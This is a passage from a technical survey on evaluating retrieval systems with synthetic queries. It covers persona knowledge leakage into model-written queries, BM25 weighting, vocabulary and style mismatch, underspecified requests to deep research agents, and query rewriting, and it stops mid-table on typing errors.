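A persona prompt can also describe what the user knows, but models follow this part of the instruction badly. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six language models reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had taken. They prompted the models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might not always answer correctly. The pupils used for comparison got 69% of the questions right, and the models got between 96% and 99%. GPT-5.4 was less realistic than the smaller GPT-4o-mini because it made even fewer mistakes. Random guessing got 38% right, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

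Balog and Bakken narrowed the gap by restricting the information the model could use. In their simulator, the model first extracts a limited number of statements from the text, then has to answer from those alone. This worked better than giving a model the full text and asking it to behave like a child.

A model may also claim ignorance and still use what it knows. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), personas rated obscure products, chemicals and organisations on a seven-point scale. Each real item had an invented twin with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a fibre supplement. The prompt stated that the persona had never heard of the item. When the researchers asked two of the models directly, with 96 questions each, the personas never claimed to know a real item. Yet across five models, real items with a good record scored 0.32 points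 higher than their twins.

Familiar-sounding names could explain some of that difference, but the results for household chemicals are harder to explain this way. Chemicals with favourable documented facts scored 0.29 points above their twins, while those with unfavourable ones scored 0.57 points below, so the ratings followed facts that the persona was not supposed to know. The twins were not perfectly matched, and the researchers had no ratings from people who really didn't know the items. Still, the result means that asking a simulated novice what it knows is a poor way to check what knowledge it will use.

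Neither experiment involved search queries, and both concerned personas who know less than the model. An expert persona is not necessarily safer, because even someone who knows a lot about a subject has not read the documents that a search is about to find.

### The information boundary

A person writing their first search query can draw only on their situation, which a backstory describes, and what they already know. They can't yet use terms they would learn only by reading the results. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, call this limit the information-access boundary and measure how often queries written by language models cross it.

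One example comes from UQV100, a collection of queries that crowd workers wrote from backstories. In this backstory, a friend who visited the UK during the mad cow outbreak is worried about their health. Someone given this backstory might type "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A language model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob". Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease is the human illness linked to mad cow disease, so the query already contains much of what the friend is trying to find out. None of the workers used these medical terms, and the backstory does not contain them.

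People use unusual words too, so an unusual term doesn't always mean that a query has crossed the boundary. One worker's query on this subject contained "affect", which fewer than 2% of the workers used. Measures of how closely synthetic queries resemble human ones, such as those Kruff and colleagues reviewed, would treat both "affect" and "prion" as rare words. Ma and colleagues therefore sort each concept (a word, name or short phrase) by where it could have come from. They apply the following rules in order, and the first match decides the category.

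| Origin | Rule |
|---|---|
| Backstory | The concept, or a close paraphrase, appears in the backstory |
| Common among people | At least 10% of the workers who saw this backstory used it |
| Rare among people | At least one worker used it, but fewer than 10% |
| Generic | It is a very common word or a stock search term, such as "guidance" |
| Answer-side | No worker used it, but it is one of the 200 most characteristic terms of the relevant documents and appears in at least two of them |
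| Unassigned | None of the above |

The intrusion rate of a query is then:

**intrusion rate = answer-side concepts ÷ all non-generic concepts**

Suppose a query has six concepts, of which one is generic and two are answer-side. Its intrusion rate is 2/5, or 40%.

The workers' own queries have a rate of zero by definition, because any concept that a worker used cannot count as answer-side. The measure therefore cannot show that people avoid answer-side concepts better than models do. Ma and colleagues instead use it to compare prompts, models and information needs.

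### How often the models crossed it

Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek wrote queries for all 100 UQV100 backstories under five kinds of prompt. Each model wrote 20 queries for each backstory and prompt, and removing duplicates left 77,004. Three of the prompts gave the model only the backstory. The plain prompt did not mention knowledge, the expert prompt instructed the model to write as a domain expert, and the boundary prompt instructed it, with an example, to avoid concepts that the backstory did not support.

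As a check on the method, the other two prompts broke the rule by including either excerpts from relevant documents or ten characteristic terms from them. As expected, these produced the highest intrusion rates, 8.02% and 10.16%.

| Prompt | Intrusion rate | Queries with at least one answer-side concept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.84% | 33.5% |
| Expert | 5.60% | 41.5% |
| Boundary | 6.28% | 20.7% |

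Across all five prompts, 7.40% of non-generic concepts were answer-side, and answer-side concepts appeared for 97 of the 100 backstories. Two of the prompts revealed document text. The average for the other three was about 6.2%.

The expert prompt has the lowest intrusion rate but the highest share of affected queries. Both can be true because its queries were longer, averaging 17.9 tokens (words or parts of words) against 12.2 for the plain prompt. For example, if three of ten plain queries with five concepts each contain one answer-side concept, the rate is 3 out of 50, or 6%. If four of ten expert queries with eight concepts each contain one, more queries are affected, but the rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. The share of affected queries is more useful to a developer who wants to know how many test queries a real user could not have written.

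Telling the model about the boundary helped, but one query in five still crossed it. Switching models made little difference to the average rate, and the most capable models were not the best at avoiding answer-side concepts, which appeared in about 37% of GPT-5.4's queries and 28% of those from the older GPT-4.1. The information need accounted for about 67% of the variation in average intrusion rates, while the prompt and the model each accounted for less than 1%. The rate for individual needs ranged from zero to 17.2%, so checking only a handful of backstories could easily give the wrong impression of a whole test set.

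A model that writes questions from a document can see the answer, unlike a person who needs to ask. Of the five prompts, the one with document excerpts is closest to this procedure, although it also included a backstory. Its intrusion rate was only a little higher than the plain prompt's, which suggests that models use much of the answer's vocabulary even when they have seen no document.

### How reliable the labels are

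The automatic rules for flagging concepts are often too strict. Three annotators examined 220 flagged concepts, seeing only the backstory, the query and the concept. They decided where an ordinary person could have learned each concept before searching.

| Likely origin | Share of flagged concepts |
|---|---|
| The person would have to research it | 45.5% |
| Personal experience | 22.7% |
| Common knowledge | 22.3% |
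| The backstory | 9.5% |

By the strict standard, which accepts only concepts that require research, the rules were right 45.5% of the time, below the 50% that Ma and colleagues had set in advance as the threshold for a stronger claim. By the loose standard, which also accepts personal experience, they were right 68.2% of the time. If the sample is typical, the overall rate of 7.40% would fall to roughly 3.4% by the strict standard and 5.0% by the loose one.

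Ma and colleagues argue that terms from common knowledge and personal experience can still be unrealistic, because a person may know a word without thinking to type it in a first search. That is plausible, but the only evidence is that none of the workers used the word, and another hundred workers might have. Most of the concepts that the annotators traced to the backstory were combinations, such as "fistula treatment" from a backstory that mentions a fistula and treatment separately.

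The rate also depends on how the rules define a characteristic term. Considering only the top ten terms in the relevant documents, instead of the top 200, lowered the rate from 6.2% to 1.9%. The prompts stayed in broadly the same order under every setting the researchers tried, with the boundary prompt lowest and the prompts with document text highest. The comparison between prompts is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

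### Removing the flagged queries

Since no prompt kept answer-side concepts out of the queries entirely, Ma and colleagues tried selecting queries afterwards. They pooled the queries from the three prompts without document text, between 455 and 770 for each backstory, and picked the one with the fewest answer-side concepts. For 99 of the 100 backstories, that query had none. The average intrusion rate was 0.06% for the selected queries, compared with 6.23% for queries chosen at random. Five candidates per backstory were enough to find a clean query for 95% of the backstories. For the one backstory without a clean query, the models produced some after the researchers added a list of terms to avoid to the prompt.

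The chosen queries had a lower nDCG@10 than random ones (0.157 against 0.176). Requiring the chosen query to use a reasonable share of words common among the workers raised the score to 0.174.

The 99% refers to cases that the automatic rules detect, and the same rules chose the queries and scored the result. Any answer-side term that the rules miss would remain. The method also needs dozens of human queries and a set of labelled relevant documents for every information need. Teams that depend on synthetic queries usually have neither, and a team with both can use them to test its retriever directly.

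A team might ask a second language model whether an ordinary person would know each term. Ma and colleagues tried this with six models. Of the concepts that people had marked as requiring research, the models classed 16% to 32% as common knowledge. The models agreed with each other much more than with people, so a second model will tend to approve terms that the first should not have used.

### Effects on retrieval scores

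Queries that contain part of the answer might retrieve it more easily. Ma and colleagues ran the workers' and the models' queries through BM25 and scored the results with UQV100's existing labels.

| Queries | nDCG@10 | bpref | Top-ten results with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.203 | 0.169 | 91% |
| Boundary prompt | 0.180 | 0.192 | 74% |
| Plain prompt | 0.161 | 0.213 | 59% |
| Expert prompt | 0.140 | 0.214 | 47% |

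Simulated experts scored lowest and crowd workers highest on nDCG@10, but the reverse was true on bpref. The results differ because the two metrics treat unjudged documents differently. nDCG@10 counts them as irrelevant, and more than half of the simulated experts' top-ten results were unjudged. Bpref ignores them and measures how often judged relevant documents rank above judged irrelevant ones.

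Ma and colleagues conclude that nDCG@10 underrates the models' queries because they retrieve good documents that the original assessors never saw. That may be right, but the bpref results don't settle it. When a reranker reordered BM25's results, the crowd workers' queries scored higher on bpref too, at 0.209 against 0.140 to 0.187 for the various prompts. Deciding which set of queries does better would take new relevance judgments for the documents the models' queries retrieved, like those Bailey and colleagues paid for when they collected the workers' queries. Without them, a developer cannot tell from the scores whether the system serves simulated experts better or worse than ordinary people.

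Answer-side concepts explain very little of the overall difference. The choice of prompt accounted for 0.9% of the variation in nDCG@10 between queries, and adding the intrusion rate to the statistical model raised the explained share to 2.1%. Most of the difference seems to come from the models' different overall vocabulary, which leads BM25 to parts of the collection that the assessors did not cover.

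The concepts do matter in the queries that contain them. When the researchers deleted the answer-side terms from 14,755 queries, nDCG@10 fell by 0.066 on average, more than when they deleted the same number of other content words. The score fell from 0.165 to 0.117 for queries with one answer-side term and from 0.208 to 0.116 for queries with two or more. These queries had benefited from words that the searcher probably would not have had. Only about a third of the queries from the backstory-only prompts contained such a term, which is one reason the effect nearly disappears in the average.

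nDCG@10 fell slightly when the researchers added an answer-side term to 289 queries that had none. Unjudged documents may again account for part of the fall, since bpref rose slightly. The test was harsh because they always added the rarest available term, whether or not it suited the query.

Of the three prompts, the expert prompt also produced system rankings that agreed least with those from the workers' queries. With three word-matching systems, tau averaged 0.31 for the expert prompt and 0.49 for the boundary prompt. Tau is a crude measure with so few systems, but neither figure is high enough to justify choosing a retriever based on these queries.

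### Would a real specialist type these terms?

Crowd workers set the standard for human queries in this experiment, but a neurologist might well type "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob" without having seen the term in the search results. Ma and colleagues concede that their method may count too many intrusions for expert personas. The objection is a good one. The share of expert queries that a real expert could not have written is not 41.5% and could be much lower.

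Asking for expertise does not explain the results of the plain prompt, which did not ask for any but still produced flagged terms in a third of its queries. The backstories also fit experts poorly because they describe ordinary web searches, such as one by someone worried about a friend's trip. A neurologist in that position would already know the symptoms and would search for something else, or not search at all. Giving an expert persona a layperson's problem produces questions in specialist vocabulary that few specialists would need to ask.

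Studies of real searches partly support the objection. *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior* (White, Dumais and Teevan, 2009) compared the web searches of experts and non-experts in medicine, finance, law and computer science. Experts wrote longer queries with more technical words, so a model that adds technical vocabulary reproduces a real difference between the two groups.

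Experts' queries can be longer than novices' and still be very short. *How Users Search and What They Search for in the Medical Domain* (Palotti, Hanbury and colleagues, 2015) cites studies in which queries to PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, had a median of three terms, and most users of TRIP, a search engine aimed at doctors, typed one. *On the impact of domain expertise on query formulation* (Tamine and Chouquet, 2016) describes a log of 202,905 searches of patient records by 533 medical professionals. The queries tended to leave out details, and 18.9% contained an acronym. *Online Searching as a Practice for Evidence-Based Medicine* recorded 311 queries from doctors and medical students at a neonatal unit in Malaysia. About 30% of the queries had no medical terms, and the rest averaged 1.4 medical terms each.

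The simulated experts' queries, at 17.9 tokens, are much longer than those in the search logs. The comparison is rough, because some of these logs are about twenty years old and come from specialised search engines, and about a third of PubMed's users are not medical experts. People may also write more to a chatbot than to a search box. Even so, a specialist who types only "vCJD" tests a retriever differently from a model that spells everything out. A dense retriever may fail on the acronym if it was rare in the training data, while the long query gives the same retriever plenty of context.

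Having specialists and laypeople write queries for the same needs would answer the objection directly. Tamine and Chouquet did this with more than a hundred medical cases from earlier search contests, recruiting medical experts and novices separately. Expertise affected both how people worded their queries and which documents they considered relevant, and people with similar expertise often disagreed about relevance. Retrieval systems also ranked differently depending on whether experts or novices judged the results. A test for experts may therefore need experts' relevance labels as well as their queries. Alaofi and colleagues used one set of labels for every profile, which they list as a limitation of their study.

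A team with access to a few specialists can also use the specialists' queries as examples in the prompt. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026), which tests searches for scientific papers, found that queries written by a model alone were too formal and contained too many constraints. Its own generator gives the model similar queries written by people as examples. In blind comparisons between 150 of the resulting queries and human ones, the judges saw no difference in realism 78% of the time and split almost evenly on the rest. The judges assessed how the queries looked, not whether the two kinds would retrieve the same papers.

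## Specific and colloquial queries

Simulated experts and novices write queries that differ in several ways at once. Developers often sort these queries into just two groups, specific and colloquial, and report one score for each. A low score on the colloquial queries can mean that the retriever matches everyday words badly, or that the queries left out a detail it needed. A better retriever would help only with the first problem.

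### Four differences in one contrast

The examples below all concern refunds for parking permits. They assume that the city's page uses the words "visitor permit" and "refund".

| What differs | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| How far the query narrows the target | refund for unused Zone C visitor permits | parking refund |
| Whether it uses the documents' words | visitor permit refund | guest pass reimbursement |
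| Length and form | visitor permit refund | How can I get a refund for a visitor permit? |
| Register | May I request a refund for a visitor permit? | hey can I get a refund on a visitor permit |

Vocabulary and register often change together, but formal wording can also fail to match a page. For example, "reimbursement" is more formal than "refund" but doesn't match a page that uses only "refund". This is called a lexical gap or vocabulary mismatch. A query is underspecified when it lacks a detail needed to identify what the person wants.

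A colloquial query can be precise. For example, "who's the kid of the director behind the 1996 flick Mukhyamantri?" identifies a single film by title and year, and the title gives even BM25 a rare word to match. The query is adapted from a benchmark that Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) present in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*.

A technical query can be vague. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (Rossi, Mariani and colleagues, 2026) discusses a question about equipment on a ship, "What should I do if the CIP pump leaks?" The question identifies the pump but not the location of the leak, which could be at the mechanical seals, the pipe fittings or somewhere else.

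A one-word query can also be specific. The log of the chATLAS assistant at CERN includes the query "EMPFlow", which identifies the right page if the collection has exactly one about EMPFlow, but is underspecified if fifty pages discuss it. A test that equated short queries with vague ones would misclassify the query when there is only one such page. Whether a query is specific therefore depends on the collection as well as the wording.

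### How BM25 weights a word

BM25's preference for rare words comes from a weight called inverse document frequency (IDF). For a word found in *n* of a collection's *N* documents, the weight is:

**IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))**

In a collection of 10,000 documents, a word found in 10 of them has a weight of ln(1 + 9,990.5/10.5), or about 6.9. A word found in 2,000 has a weight of ln(1 + 8,000.5/2,000.5), or about 1.6. Matching the rare word adds more to a document's score than matching four words as common as the second.

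BM25 then adjusts each weight for how often the word occurs in the document and how long the document is. If a document of average length contains each matching query word once, the adjustment has no effect, and the document's score is the sum of those words' weights.

Suppose a hospital has an index of 10,000 one-line entries, including these two:

> Management of epistaxis in patients taking anticoagulants
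>
> When to stop taking blood thinners before surgery

A clinician searches for "epistaxis management anticoagulants", while a patient with the same question types "stop nosebleed taking blood thinners". Epistaxis is the medical word for a nosebleed, and anticoagulants are blood thinners. The counts in this example are invented, and both entries are assumed to be of average length.

| Searcher | Word | Entries containing it | Weight | In the epistaxis entry | In the surgery entry |
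|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | epistaxis | 10 | 6.9 | Yes | No |
| Clinician | anticoagulants | 100 | 4.6 | Yes | No |
| Clinician | management | 2,000 | 1.6 | Yes | No |
| Patient | nosebleed | 0 | Never used | No | No |
| Patient | thinners | 50 | 5.3 | No | Yes |
| Patient | stop | 1,000 | 2.3 | No | Yes |
| Patient | blood | 2,000 | 1.6 | No | Yes |
| Patient | taking | 2,000 | 1.6 | Yes | Yes |

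On the clinician's query, the epistaxis entry scores 13.1 and the surgery entry scores 0. On the patient's query, they score 1.6 and 10.8, so the patient gets advice about an operation. "Nosebleed" is the most informative word in the patient's query, but it adds nothing to any score because it appears nowhere in the index.

The patient's query is about as precise as the clinician's. Its only disadvantage is that the hospital's entry uses different words. The clinician's query would have the same disadvantage in a collection of leaflets for patients.

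### Official and everyday words for the same need

Sapru (2026), in *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, measured this effect on public benefits in the United States. The collection had 51 passages, each stating one eligibility rule. Sapru wrote each of 25 questions twice, once in the language of government agencies and once in plain language, with the same correct passages for both versions. For example, agencies write "Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program" where many people say "food stamps".

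BM25 placed a correct passage in its first five results for all 25 official questions but only 11 of the plain ones. It ranked a correct passage first for 84% of the official questions and 16% of the plain ones. It never succeeded on a plain question when it failed on the official version. On average, the official questions shared 63% of their content words with the correct passage, compared with 11% for the plain questions.

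The two versions of each question are meant to express the same need, although one person wrote them all and decided that they matched. Some pairs also differ in what the asker knows. An official question can name the Low Income Home Energy Assistance Program, while its plain version asks for help because "my heat is about to get shut off". That person may learn the programme's name only by finding the passage, so the name is an answer-side concept. A test that used only the official wording would therefore rely on knowledge that many applicants lack.

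Sapru tested BM25 and two other methods that depend on shared words, but no dense retriever. The results show how badly word matching can fail on plain language, but not how common such failures are, because the questions did not come from applicants.

### What dense retrieval recovers

A dense retriever may match a patient's word "nosebleed" to the medical term "epistaxis". *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) describes a query containing "womb" whose correct passage used "uterus". BM25 failed to find the passage, but a method built on a dense retriever's vectors found it.

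Searching in one language for documents in another is a stronger test, because the questions and documents share almost no words. Reza, Maria and Nimi (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval Fail?*, ran 900 farming questions against 2,882 passages from official publications in Bangladesh. When both were in Bengali, BM25 ranked the correct passage in its top ten for 50.6% of the questions, and a dense retriever for 46.4%. When they translated only the questions into English, BM25 fell to 0.4%, but the dense retriever still reached 42.5%.

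The same dense retriever did very badly on one group of Bengali questions.

| Questions | BM25, Hit@10 | Dense retrieval, Hit@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Colloquial questions from farmers | 52.3% | 9.3% |
| Formal questions about safety | 53.9% | 97.0% |

Reza and colleagues attribute the dense retriever's results entirely to register. In one example, a farmer describes chickpea leaves turning yellow and drooping, while the passage names wilt disease. But the two groups of questions also differ in subject. The safety questions contain chemical codes and names of crop varieties, which narrow the target, while the farmers' questions describe symptoms that several diseases may share. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of register, vocabulary and how narrowly each question defines its target, and only rewording the same questions could separate them.

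Vocabulary alone is also an unlikely explanation. The farmers' questions shared fewer words with their passages than the safety questions did, yet BM25 scored almost the same on both. This may be partly because this version of BM25 also matched pairs of adjacent characters, so it could give credit for parts of words. The dense retriever was also sensitive to its settings, and its overall score fell from 46.4% to 6.3% when it used a setting meant for comparing sentences instead of the one meant for search.

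Retrieval by similarity of meaning can also return the wrong kind of document. In *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), users ask about a software vulnerability and need the vendor's release note for the fix. Announcements of the vulnerability resemble the question more closely than the release note does, so dense retrievers rank them higher. A small dense model succeeded on 13% of the queries, and one with fifteen times as many parameters succeeded on only 7%. The paper attributes this drop to the larger model's stronger association between the question and the announcements.

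### Changing the style and keeping the question

In the largest study of style, *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) reworded questions from four question-answering datasets while keeping their meaning the same. For each dataset and style, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 5,000 questions, using three prompts for each question, to make them less formal, harder to read or more polite. They also made the grammar worse by translating questions into Afrikaans and back, and added typing errors in a separate test.

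Two dense retrievers, Contriever and ModernBERT Embed, retrieved passages for each version of the questions. The table shows the drop in recall in the first five passages, as a percentage of recall on the original questions, averaged over the four datasets.

| Change | Contriever | ModernBERT Embed |
|---|---|---|
| Less formal | 22% | 12% |
| Harder to read | 14% | 14% |
| More polite | 7% | 6% |
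| Translated and back | 19% | 20% |

The most widely quoted result is that Contriever's recall fell by 40% on informal questions, from about 25% to 15%. This was on MS MARCO, a set of questions from Bing users. ModernBERT Embed's recall fell by about 16% on the same dataset, so the effect of informality depends heavily on the retriever. Comparisons between the styles are less exact because each style used a different sample of questions.

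Cao and colleagues discarded rewrites whose vectors were too far from the original's. Two annotators then checked 250 of the rest and found that about 95% would still have the same answer. But their rules allowed up to two changed characters in a name. In one published example, translation turned the ship "HMS Blankney" into "HMS Blankey". A person may overlook the missing letter, but the name is what identifies the ship. Part of the loss from translation may therefore come from damaged names rather than grammar.

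The informal questions were also about 14 tokens longer than the originals. One reads "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" Cao and colleagues argue that length does not explain the losses, since the translated questions were no longer than the originals and still did badly. Queries can therefore do worse without getting longer, but the extra words may still have hurt the informal ones. The informal questions are closer to what people say to an assistant than to the few everyday words they might type into a search box.

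Many of the correct passages stayed in the results but ranked lower. For informal questions, Contriever's average loss was 22% in the first five passages and about 11% in the first hundred. A reranker could move some of those passages back up.

The team then had nine language models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, answer questions using the first five passages that ModernBERT Embed returned. Across all the changes, including typing errors, the share of responses containing the correct answer fell by an average of 16.5%. The drop was not consistently smaller for larger models. On PopQA, a dataset about named people and things, the average loss was 22.5% with retrieval, across both retrievers, and 10.8% when the models answered from memory, so retrieval was a major source of the loss.

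Some of the measured loss also depends on how answers are scored. On informal MS MARCO questions, the largest Qwen model lost 20.7% when the researchers looked for the exact answer text, but only 4.1% when another language model judged the answers.

### Equivalent questions in adaptive RAG

In adaptive RAG, the system decides for each question whether to search and what to search for, so a change of wording can affect the decision to search as well as the ranking. Jang and colleagues took 500 questions from each of six datasets and made six variants of each question. Some variants were informal, were less readable or contained errors. Others turned the question into a statement or command, which changes its form without making it more colloquial.

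The team also asked 12 people to reword 100 questions from each dataset, with two rewrites per question. The results below show the share of responses that contained the correct answer on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The responses came from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which searched whenever signals such as its confidence in its next words suggested that it needed more information.

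| Version of the question | With BM25 | With dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.0% | 37.6% |
| Statement | 38.8% | 34.0% |
| Command | 39.4% | 36.0% |
| Informal | 29.3% | 23.0% |
| Reworded by people | 23.8% | 17.9% |

Changing the sentence form made little difference, while informal wording lowered scores by 12 to 15 points. The drop also occurred with dense retrieval. But on Natural Questions, whose questions come from Google searches, the same model with BM25 did slightly better on informal questions, answering 44.7% correctly compared with 41.8% of the originals.

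Rewording also changed whether a larger model searched at all. In up to 55% of cases, it made a different decision for at least one of the two human rewrites than for the original. On one dataset, the rate was still about 45% when the researchers turned off random variation in the model's output.

Two of the researchers checked 100 of the model-written variants against criteria that included keeping the meaning, and accepted 96% and 98% of them. The human rewrites need more caution because they cover only a fifth of the questions and because researchers who had seen the answers wrote them.

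At least one human rewrite also changed what the question asked for. The original asked which of two films had the director who was born earlier, so the correct answer was a film. The rewrite began "Who was born first", which asks for a person. A system that named the right director without mentioning the film would be marked wrong. Jang and colleagues say the human rewrites preserve the meaning, but they checked this mainly by measuring sentence similarity, which can stay high after a small change in what a question asks for.

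### Replacing technical terms with generic ones

Fincantieri, an Italian shipbuilder, has more than 100 manuals for one naval system, each with hundreds of procedures. Rossi and colleagues tested whether a RAG system could find the right procedure from an operator's description of a fault. They selected 25 sets of symptoms and wrote four questions for each. The questions varied in whether they used the manual's terms or more generic synonyms, and in whether they named the manual.

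The system used dense retrieval, which searches by similarity of meaning, and passed four blocks of text to a language model. When questions used the manual's terms, the correct block was among the four 41% of the time and ranked first 34% of the time. When they used generic synonyms, these figures fell to 19% and 10%. Dense retrieval did not compensate for the change in wording, and it missed many procedures even when the words matched.

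The researchers read the answers from the best language model and counted those unrelated to the correct procedure.

| Terms in the question | Names the manual | Does not name the manual |
|---|---|---|
| The manual's own terms | 8% wrong | 36% wrong |
| Generic synonyms | 36% wrong | 56% wrong |

Naming the manual in a question narrows the search without changing how the question describes the fault. It reduced the share of wrong answers by 20 to 28 percentage points, about as much as using the correct terms did. Each cell has 25 questions, so a difference of 8% is two questions, and small differences between cells mean little.

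Three language models also scored the answers, but their scores dropped little when questions used generic terms or left out the manual's name. The models were more lenient than the researchers, perhaps because an answer for the wrong pump can read much like an answer for the right one.

Some of these questions probably changed meaning when they were reworded. Rossi and colleagues describe the replacements as synonyms, but a generic word usually covers more things than the technical term it replaces. In a collection with hundreds of similar procedures, replacing a part's name with "component" may remove the only word that distinguishes one procedure from another. They do not report a check that would separate such cases from true synonyms, so the drop from 41% to 19% combines the effects of vocabulary mismatch and underspecification.

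### What no retriever can recover

Suppose ten different faults fit the question about the leaking pump, all equally common and each with its own procedure. A retriever that receives only the question returns the same list to every operator, whatever the fault, so its Hit@1 cannot exceed 10% and its Hit@4 cannot exceed 40%. If worn seals caused 60% of leaks, the retriever could reach a Hit@1 of 60% by always putting the seal procedure first, but the other 40% of operators would never see the right procedure at the top of the list.

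A better embedding model can't raise these limits, because the query lacks the words that would tell the ten operators apart. A system can do better only by getting the missing detail from elsewhere, such as an alarm signal, the user's location or an earlier message. A synthetic test can hide this problem. If the language model wrote the question from the page about seals, a high score may just mean that the retriever happens to rank that page first.

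*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports how models scored on questions about images, many of which leave out details. One Korean question means only "How do I do this?" and has no useful search terms without its picture. Models that could search scored 55.6 on the original questions. On versions that stated the missing details, they scored 57.6 without search and 59.7 with it, so adding the details helped more than searching with the original question.

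### Leaving details out of research requests

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) deliberately removed details in its tests of deep research agents, which are language-model systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations.

To learn what people leave out of their requests, the team studied two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one such agent. The researchers reworded their requests until they were satisfied with the answer. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and last versions, the last version contained information missing from the first. Among those pairs, 45% of the first versions lacked a limit such as a period or population, 37% a technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer.

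A language model then removed the same kinds of detail from the questions in three benchmarks, and two of the researchers checked the results. Three agents answered both versions of each question, and another model scored every answer against what the complete version asked for. These are the average scores on ResearchQA, out of 1.

| Version of the question | DR Tulu | GPT-5.4 with tools | Tongyi DeepResearch |
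|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.791 | 0.610 | 0.840 |
| Without preferences | 0.694 | 0.496 | 0.763 |
| Without limits on scope | 0.615 | 0.466 | 0.681 |
| With generic terms | 0.565 | 0.449 | 0.624 |
| Without any of these details | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.334 |

The rows cover different sets of questions because a question could lose only the details it had. Removing all of these details lowered scores by 60% to 65% on this benchmark and by 26% to 53% on the other two. Most of the real requests were missing less than that, as only 21% of the 176 first versions lacked more than one kind of information.

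Unlike the style studies, this one changed what the questions meant. One question asked about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the question left out the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. That answer may have suited the shortened question, but not the person who had asked about a tonsillectomy.

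Generic terms had a similar effect when they removed a necessary distinction. Replacing the species *Duddingtonia flagrans* with "a fungus" lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.25. But in a question about purifying biogas, replacing "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent" raised the score from 0.59 to 0.84. The effect of losing a term depends on the rest of the question, which in this case gave the agent enough information to find the right materials.

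The share of cited documents that supported the claims citing them did not fall significantly, even when the questions had lost all three kinds of detail. An answer can be well sourced and still address the wrong need, so a RAG test that only checks whether answers are faithful to their documents will not detect underspecified queries.

### Rewriting the query or asking the user

These studies mostly sent the reworded query straight to a retriever or an agent. Many deployed systems rewrite queries first, and some ask the user for more information, so a test of the retriever alone may overstate the problem. But the measured benefits of rewriting are uneven.

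A simple list of equivalent terms can help a lot with vocabulary mismatch. Sapru added official terms to the plain-language questions, such as "supplemental nutrition assistance program" for "food stamps". The number of questions with a correct passage in BM25's first five results rose from 11 to 20 out of 25. The same person wrote the list and the questions, so Sapru treats this as an upper limit. New users would use expressions that the list lacks.

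A language model can rewrite a query without such a list, but it sometimes replaces words that were already right. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting improved dense retrieval for 30 of the 50 TREC-COVID queries, worsened it for 16 and left 4 unchanged. Replacing "2019-nCOV" with "COVID-19", the name most papers in the collection used, raised one query's nDCG@10 from 0.32 to 0.87. On a set of financial questions that already matched their documents well, rewriting reduced the overlap in vocabulary.

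The best rewrite also depends on the retriever. *Reason to Retrieve* (2025) notes that BM25 needs words that appear in the documents, while a dense retriever needs enough context to place the query near the right passages. Its method therefore expands short fragments into descriptive prose before dense retrieval. In a hybrid system that uses both retrievers, a single rewriting step may not suit them equally.

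Cao and colleagues tested HyDE, in which a language model writes an imagined answer and the retriever searches for documents similar to it. On PopQA with ModernBERT Embed, HyDE improved retrieval by an average of 2.6% for questions with changed style or typing errors, but made it 5.4% worse for the original questions and 11% worse for the translated ones. A reranker was more useful, improving retrieval by 16.6% for the altered questions and 7.4% for the originals, which narrowed the gap between them but did not close it.

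HyDE also failed on the software vulnerabilities in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*. A model with 70 billion parameters wrote imagined release notes, but these were still more similar to the vulnerability announcements than to the real release notes. Only looking up documents by the product or component they concerned solved the problem.

Rossi and colleagues suggest rewriting queries automatically for the ship manuals but did not test it. Rewriting might replace a generic term with the technical one when the generic term has only one likely meaning. When several procedures fit the query, the rewriter could choose the wrong one, and the operator may not notice.

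An agent can ask the user instead of guessing, but the research agents seldom did. On the ResearchQA questions without any of the three kinds of detail, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 18.1% of runs, Tongyi DeepResearch in 1.2% and DR Tulu in 0.2%. In most of the other runs, the agents answered without any sign that they had noticed the missing information.

Sometimes an agent stated an assumption and continued. In three of the four conditions, these runs lost more quality than runs where the agent noticed no problem. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice a problem mainly when a request is especially ambiguous, so the comparison does not show that stating assumptions makes answers worse. They did not measure how much answers improved after a user replied to a clarifying question.

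## Typing errors and broken grammar

One wrong letter can make a query fail, even if the query otherwise names exactly what the searcher wants in the words the documents use. People read past most typing errors, but a retriever compares words or pieces of words, and a single wrong letter can change both.

### One misspelled query in two retrievers

In the hospital example, the clinician's query was "epistaxis management anticoagulants". BM25 gave the correct entry 13.1 points: 6.9 for "epistaxis", 4.6 for "anticoagulants" and 1.6 for "management". The table shows the effect of one error, assuming that the misspelled words appear nowhere in the index and that the words are spread evenly over the entries.

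| Query | Score of the epistaxis entry | Other entries with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| epistaxis management anticoagulants | 13.1 | Probably none |
| epistaxis **managment** anticoagulants | 11.5 | Probably none |
| **epistaxsis** management anticoagulants | 6.2 | About 19 |

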